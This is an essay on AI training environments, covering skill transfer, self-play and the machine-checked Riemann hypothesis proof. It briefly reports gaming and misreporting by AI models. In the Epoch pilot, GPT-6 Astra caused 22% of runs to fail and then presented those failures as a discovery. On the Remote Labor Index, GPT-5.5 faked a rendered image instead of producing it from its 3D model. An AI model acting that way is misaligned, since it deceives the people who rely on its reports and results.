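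Studies of shorter reasoning problems give mixed results. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra scores by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. Some apparent losses were only formatting problems, because after code training a base model sometimes answered other questions in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

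The order of training also affects transfer. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained on science alone, while a model trained in the reverse order scored 2.5 points higher. Logic and puzzles gained much less from training on other subjects. The researchers suspect this is because the pre-training corpus contains too little of them. If so, transfer is weakest for skills the corpus covers poorly, where developers need it most.

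### From exact answers to open-ended work

Most environments reward results that a program can check, but much professional work doesn't produce such results. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) examines transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks by varying the prompts and the type of reward separately. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the responses, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems with known answers. But rewards from a program that checks answers improved open-ended responses only up to a plateau, regardless of the prompts used.

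That is the opposite of the direction the bet depends on, which is from checkable tasks to other work. The first result also suggests that much of the gain in mathematics came from drawing out an existing ability, because chat practice teaches little mathematics. Similarly, around the beginning of 2025, Educating Silicon noted that OpenAI's o1 had improved enormously in mathematics and code but hardly at all in writing, and concluded that developers might have to "brute force" one field after another.

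Patel also doubts that short tasks prepare a model for long ones. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when people use it with long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which concerns how much text a model has in view. A long job also requires recovering from mistakes. A model that avoids a fatal mistake in 95% of working hours will finish a 40-hour project only 13% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. The controlled evidence is more encouraging but limited to modest increases in length. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, for example, practice carried over to problems only a few operations longer.

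### Adding more environments

The bet is about thousands of environments, so results from five small ones can't refute it. Several studies from 2026 vary the number of environments, but on a much smaller scale.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with 50, 75 and 85 environments for using software tools. At every model size, scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose each time environments were added. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the paper attributes to overlap among the later environments. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so one would expect a smaller gain even without overlap.

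*EnvScaler* (2026) generated its tool environments automatically. Supervised fine-tuning in these environments raised the average scores of three models by 4 to 12 points on three outside benchmarks, and reinforcement learning added more, though small models had trouble generalising. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems in four kinds of programming environment improved more on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The variety of environments probably helped, but the difference may also be due to using synthetic problems instead of real ones.

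Environments can differ in their harness as well as their subject. The harness is the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. Developers often keep it fixed in training, so a model can learn the quirks of that harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the harness.

More environments also leave less compute for each. *The Era of Exploration* (Jiang, 2025) separates the choice of which environments to train in from the choice of what to try inside each one. A model overfits if it has too few environments, and it learns little from any of them if it explores too little. Jiang reports that a fairly small number of environments was enough to train an agent to explore and make decisions in very different ones. Jiang and colleagues had earlier doubled an agent's generalisation on Procgen, a collection of computer-generated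 games, by improving how it explored, without adding games.

### Environments modelled on benchmarks

The tool-use studies tested their models on tool-use benchmarks, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of work. Ilya Sutskever makes a broader criticism and considers researchers the real reward hackers. He suspects that they take inspiration for training environments from the tests on which their companies want to look good, so the models excel on those tests but disappoint in use.

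Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current models resemble the first.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, proposes designing environments with different rules. A thousand more invoices in the same accounting replica would only make a model better at that replica. A builder could instead change the tax rules, rearrange the menus or add a colleague who gives incomplete answers, and the model would have to work out what had changed. This variation would make it harder to succeed by memorising techniques.

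This answers the criticism in principle, but somebody still has to decide what to vary. Jiang expects no clean rule for choosing environments and thinks most designers will start from their own fields. A team under pressure to raise a benchmark score could easily produce many variations on that benchmark.

Ordinary work that developers didn't design tasks around is a better test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models were given the jobs that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better on well-defined work such as data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models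 it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models also fell short of the standard for an employee. We would expect these results if skills carried over mainly to work that resembles the checkable tasks models practise on, though open-ended work may simply be harder.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence from real work. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. They include architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects,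 or about six.

Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). No model from the first round did work nearly this broad, so it is hard to maintain that practice produces only narrow skills.

Environments can't account for all of the improvement, however, because the testing conditions also changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this change for an intermediate round in which Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

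| Condition | First round, 2025 | Intermediate round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, always under $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Checking the work | Mostly left to the agent | A second agent criticises it and the first revises it |

The models also differ in more than their training environments. The score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and Anthropic describes the newer model as better at coding, reasoning and vision. Better vision alone could turn a useless floor plan into an acceptable one. More pre-training, better data and longer reasoning may also have contributed, and we can't tell from the scores how much each did.

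Even if environments caused most of the rise, that wouldn't prove that skills transfer to other work, because the models could have practised tasks very similar to the ones tested. The makers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them, but developers can still buy tasks in 3D modelling or animation that closely resemble them.

The index also leaves out the work for which skill transfer matters most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team, open-ended roles, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each remaining project has a complete brief and a fixed set of files, so a developer could rerun it repeatedly. Even a score of 100% would not show that a model could do the kinds of work the index excludes, such as winning a lawsuit.

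Repeatable work can also be hard to grade. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tuned on earlier models estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to detect this, and training with a judge that doesn't would reward the fake.

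The index is somewhat reassuring about short and long tasks, because success rates did not fall as the time a professional had needed rose. Agents finished some long jobs in minutes and failed at quick ones such as transcribing music. Outside fields like coding, the time a task takes a person is evidently a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model.

### Leaving out a whole occupation

Patel calls the reach of this training an open empirical question. A large developer could answer it by leaving an occupation out of training on purpose. The useful measure would be

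transfer ratio = gain without practice in the occupation / gain with practice in it

In Xi and colleagues' experiment with the larger model, the ratio was 3.4 / 41.5, or about 0.08. If the bet is right, this ratio will approach 1 as the number of environments grows.

To test this, the developer would train copies of one model with the same compute and the same number of tasks, spread over 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 environments, none of them involving legal work. For comparison, another copy at each level would also train on legal tasks. After training, lawyers would write new cases and grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Every copy would get the same tools, time and budget, controls that the Remote Labor Index comparisons lack. Some cases should last for weeks and introduce new facts along the way, because the hypothesis is that a model can learn a job within a session.

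If the ratio rose steadily and reached, say, 0.8 at 10,000 environments, developers could stop trying to cover every occupation. If it levelled off at 0.2, they would need separate environments for each occupation, and another method, such as learning on the job, for work that can't be rerun.

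## Can people still supply the signal once models surpass them?

Lawyers can grade the cases in such an experiment because they are still better at legal work than the models. If models surpass them, the models will have little left to learn from lawyers' demonstrations, and lawyers' grades may become unreliable too.

### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily obtain from human skill or from things people have built. It admits that the concept is vague. Roughly, a demonstration by a skilled undergraduate falls below the ceiling, and one by a leading expert comes close to it.

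Developers have so far improved their data by bringing it closer to this ceiling. Filters remove pages far below it, and rewriting produces more text near it. When OpenAI pays former bankers for financial models, it buys skill the bankers already have. Replication training also draws on existing skill, because the original program sets the standard and a model gets no extra reward for writing a better one.

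Once models surpass human experts, somebody has to construct the training data. A model could spend a long time designing an experiment, and its successor could then train to produce an equally good design quickly. The core idea of iterated distillation and amplification is to repeat this cycle. Models could also build environments that reward better software than any that now exists. Both approaches use scarce compute, and Forethought expects them to be harder than copying an expert.

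In competition mathematics, developers may already have passed the ceiling. In the NVIDIA experiment, Qwen improved far more from training on a reasoning model's traces than on former competitors' solutions, and progress in mathematics has not visibly slowed since. Forethought similarly says of its own argument that data has been nearing the ceiling in many fields, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small. But mathematics has unusually reliable graders, so it may be a poor guide to other fields.

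### New techniques without a literature

Forethought also argues that if a model invents something as important as the Transformer, there will be no literature about it to train on. Current models know the Transformer from the mass of human writing about it. The inventing model may not understand its own discovery well either, just as Einstein in 1917 understood general relativity far less well than physicists do now.

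The model could write a paper for its successor's corpus, but a few papers would teach the successor little. The model would also need to generate tutorials, worked examples and code, which takes extra compute that developers needn't spend on today's techniques. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". A developer could avoid it by staying with familiar techniques, but would then miss some promising ones.

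In the Manufactoria experiment, a model learned an invented programming language through practice. A new machine-learning technique is much harder to master than a toy language, but the experiment suggests that practice can replace some of the missing text about it, at lower cost, where a developer can grade the results.

### Does progress slow down or stop?

Forethought concludes that both problems will slow progress without stopping it. Its essay is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought expects the loss of human-made data to make every step harder by about the same proportion, so each step would still take less time than the one before.

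This holds if the proportion is constant. Suppose that, with no handicap, the first step would take 12 months and each later step would take 20% less time than the one before it.

| Step | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap starts at 50% longer and the multiplier grows by 30% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 19.5 |
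| 4 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

Progress starts later but still accelerates if the handicap is constant, and it gradually slows if the handicap grows fast enough. In this example, the threshold is growth of 25% per step.

For the paradigm tax, Forethought has a good reason to expect no such growth. Once models can learn a new idea from a few examples, they no longer need a large literature about it. The case is weaker for data quality, because better data requires someone or something to recognise better work, and that may become harder as the work improves. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but nobody has measured this.

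### Why checking can outrun teaching

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Many tasks are likewise easier to check than to do, so an expert can reward work that she recognises as correct but could not have demonstrated herself.

Nobody can write a demonstration for an open problem, because nobody knows the solution. But if a model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts and a checker can identify that success, reinforcement learning can make such successes more frequent. For this reason, Forethought thinks experts already build environments that yield data beyond what people could produce themselves.

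The advantage disappears if checking the work requires the same understanding as doing it. A client can't tell whether a lawyer chose the best of several strategies without knowing a good deal of law. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the rewards given by judge models as limited by the judge's own competence.

### The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

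In mathematics, software can check a proof even if no one understands the argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that they use computers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no conventional paper because written versions ran to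 more than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to test Lean code written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified within a day that the proof met all four of his criteria:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.
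2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate copy of the statement from Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in Lean. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that one checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the proof and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. People are taking longer to understand it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also verified the code, and is writing a readable account with the help of AI models. The 22 November draft, linked in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has 265 pages and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

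The checkers certified work that no person had done, before mathematicians had a complete readable account of it. They checked a finished proof, but the same kind of program can also score millions of attempts during training, as it did for AlphaProof. A mathematician who couldn't follow the proofs could still run such training.

People still supplied a lot. Riemann posed the problem, Mathlib's contributors wrote the acceptance test, and Alpöge steered the search. He began in an easier setting, then moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

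The acceptance test is easy to get wrong. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for about 38 of those results the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. But a training run that rewarded any valid Lean proof would also reward a model for proving an easier theorem, so someone has to specify the theorem beforehand.

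Few fields have an automatic checker like Lean. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that tasks elsewhere are often ambiguous and depend on social convention, and that no compiler can check them. Software tests can be run on a billing system in seconds, but no program can certify a legal strategy or a diagnosis the way Lean certifies a proof.

### Environments written by models

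Where a program can check the work, models can also take over much of the job of building tasks. ClawEnvKit, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *ClawEnvKit*, creates office tasks for agents in three stages:

1. A parser turns a request, such as ten email tasks of medium difficulty, into a list of required actions, objects and constraints.
2. A generator writes the instruction, chooses the tools, fills simulated services with data and specifies how to score an attempt.
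3. A validator checks that the parts are consistent, that the task covers everything in the request and that an agent could solve it. After three failed retries, the system discards the task.

The score is a weighted sum of checks on what the agent did, what it wrote and which files it created. It comes partly from the service's own records, so an agent gets no credit for an email it only claims to have sent. A judging model can contribute up to 55% of the weight.

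The system made 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. The team estimates that a comparable task takes a person about two hours, or $300 at $150 an hour. Other systems cost more but are still cheap. Lee's *The Training Grounds* (2026) reports about $4 per environment for AutoEnv. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four methods each used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments from 194 to 210 candidates, with filters rejecting the rest. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize used in its estimates, that is about 34 to 43 cents per environment.

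Cheap environments can still be poor. A judging model rated ClawEnvKit's tasks slightly clearer and more coherent than human-written ones, but it couldn't see the human tasks' grading code, which explains the gap in coherence. ClawEnvKit relies on a single language-model call to judge whether a task is solvable, and the researchers did not train any model on the tasks. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that tasks generated in one pass often only look hard, because convoluted wording hides something a comparable model can already do. Lee considers grader quality the main bottleneck now that cost no longer is.

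Other projects have trained models in generated environments. For *MintAct* (2026), coding agents wrote 3,348 simulated desktop and mobile environments with about 16,300 tasks, revising them until the tasks were solvable. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that practice on synthetic sites modelled on Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub improved performance on the live sites. Models can also write rewards. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that in robotics, reward programs from Text2Reward matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks, although human feedback helped refine the generated programs.

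### A model that plants its own bugs

The most direct comparison with human-written tasks comes from software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one 32-billion-parameter model both plant bugs in real programs and repair them.

The model first explores a program, works out how to run its tests and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens some tests to hide the bug. Automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that the original program passes its tests, that the bug makes some of them fail and that every changed file contributes to the bug. In its other role, the model repairs the program. It receives the broken code and the tests that the repair must pass, but no plain-language description of the bug.

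If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for planting a bug is

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeds or every one fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward for a bug is 0.775 if the model repairs it in one of eight attempts, but 0.10 if the model repairs it half the time. The repairer gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if they don't. Its failed repairs become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes that programmers make.

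Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a copy trained on the same programs with human-written bug reports and tests. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the skill carried over to a different kind of instruction.

People still wrote the programs and their tests, and they had to tell the model what sort of bugs to plant. When the researchers asked only for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training worked least well. Training worked best when they told the model to remove substantial pieces of code or undo old changes from the project's history.

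Wei and colleagues doubt that a model can go much further without such material. They argue that someone with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not the knowledge in real programs that doesn't follow from the language's rules.

### Why self-play stalls

Models have also set themselves problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The methods differ in how they ground the problems. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists systems that run code, treat the model's own majority answer as correct, draw questions from documents or start from labelled examples.

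Many of these systems improve at first and then stall or collapse. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared two safeguards, a filter on which problems enter training and an accurate reward for solving them, and found that the filter mattered more. In one case, the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers. Giving the problem-setter the true answers then made collapse faster, because clean problems helped the solver settle sooner on answers that agreed but were wrong. Wei and colleagues' results fit this finding. Their model did almost as well when they rewarded every valid bug equally, whatever its difficulty, so the automatic checks on the bugs evidently mattered more than the difficulty-based reward.

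Even with a perfect checker, a model can set itself useless problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean with 3,323 target problems. For each target that a solver hasn't yet proved, a second model, the conjecturer, writes a simpler related problem. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × g

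where g is a score from a third model, the guide, for how relevant and clearly stated the problem is. Problems that the solver never solves, or that are among the easiest 30%, earn nothing. A convoluted problem solved in one of eight attempts, with a guide score of 0.2, earns 0.175. A clear one solved in two of eight, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.675.

Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to write long statements full of alternatives joined by "or". These came to make up more than 80% of its problems, and the solver learned little from them. With the guide, and after about 200 rounds of practice on the targets, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts each. Because that practice gave the small model an advantage, ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. The team projects that it would level off 7% lower.

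The researchers chose the targets, and they wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial of reading generated problems and identifying their flaws. In fields without a checker, a developer would have even more to do. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* warns that models tend to set clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. It is also unclear how to measure a task's difficulty when nobody can be sure which attempts succeeded. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that problem-setters stagnate early in training and that standard measures of diversity do not detect it.

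### Rehearsing real work

Patel's idea of "dreaming" would tie self-play to a particular user's work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines a command that makes a model spend a great deal of compute building environments from what it has seen in a job. The model would practice the skills the user needs, try other strategies and reinforce the ones that work.

An accounting model might simulate the end of the month at a firm where one supplier always invoices late, and practise closing the books in different ways. If the model is wrong about why the supplier is late, the simulation will include the same error, and more practice will reinforce it. The experiments on self-play suggest that these simulations would need a filter. One option is to check each simulation against weeks of real work that the model did not use to build it.

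Patel expects the user to supply the real work and, at the end of a week, a thumbs up or down. All of the methods still rely on people, though in different ways.

| Method | What the model supplies | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Much of the argument and the formal proof | The problem, its formal statement and guidance |
| ClawEnvKit | Tasks, simulated services and scoring rules | The kind of work to practise |
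| Self-play on software bugs | Bugs, altered tests and repairs | Programs, their original tests and the kinds of bugs to plant |
| Guided self-play in Lean | Practice problems, scores for them and proofs | Target problems, the proof checker and the guide's criteria |
| Dreaming (proposed) | Simulations and practice | Real work and a verdict on it |

### If models learned from fewer examples

Developers would need far fewer tasks and traces, from people or models, if training were more sample-efficient. Forethought expects AI systems that do AI research to find a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a person's. It calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation could then supply plenty of data by recording their work for four months, which would total about 300 years of experience.

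People are the main evidence that such an algorithm is possible. Forethought also argues that learning algorithms transfer much better than the models they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both games. The Transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. If this is right, the weak transfer between simulated environments is no reason to doubt that an algorithm developed on code and mathematics could also learn accounting. Developers could test the algorithm on very different tasks, such as World of Warcraft or government IT systems.

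Forethought sees several routes to such efficiency, including better training algorithms, synthetic data and entirely new designs. The most advanced is learning from context, where models already need far fewer examples than in training. Forethought thinks models will need to store ideas in an internal form richer than words to learn a whole job this way.

So far, there is little evidence of large gains in training itself. Forethought is unsure how much language models' sample efficiency has improved over time. In one small experiment described earlier, inserting inferred thoughts into documents helped as much as having 1.8 times as much data. Patel estimates a millionfold gap between models in training and people. Closing it would take about 24 separate 1.8-fold improvements, even if all of them could be combined.

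A model that learns efficiently would still need access to the work, and many companies refuse to give it. Forethought expects exclusive arrangements, in which a model learns from one company and works only there, to overcome much of this resistance.

Timing is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to skip the other sources. Forethought expects the efficient algorithm to come from AI systems that have already automated AI research, but thinks data shortages might significantly delay that automation. For example, developers may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job. Unless people find the algorithm first, developers will need many of these traces and tasks to train the AI systems that are expected to find it.
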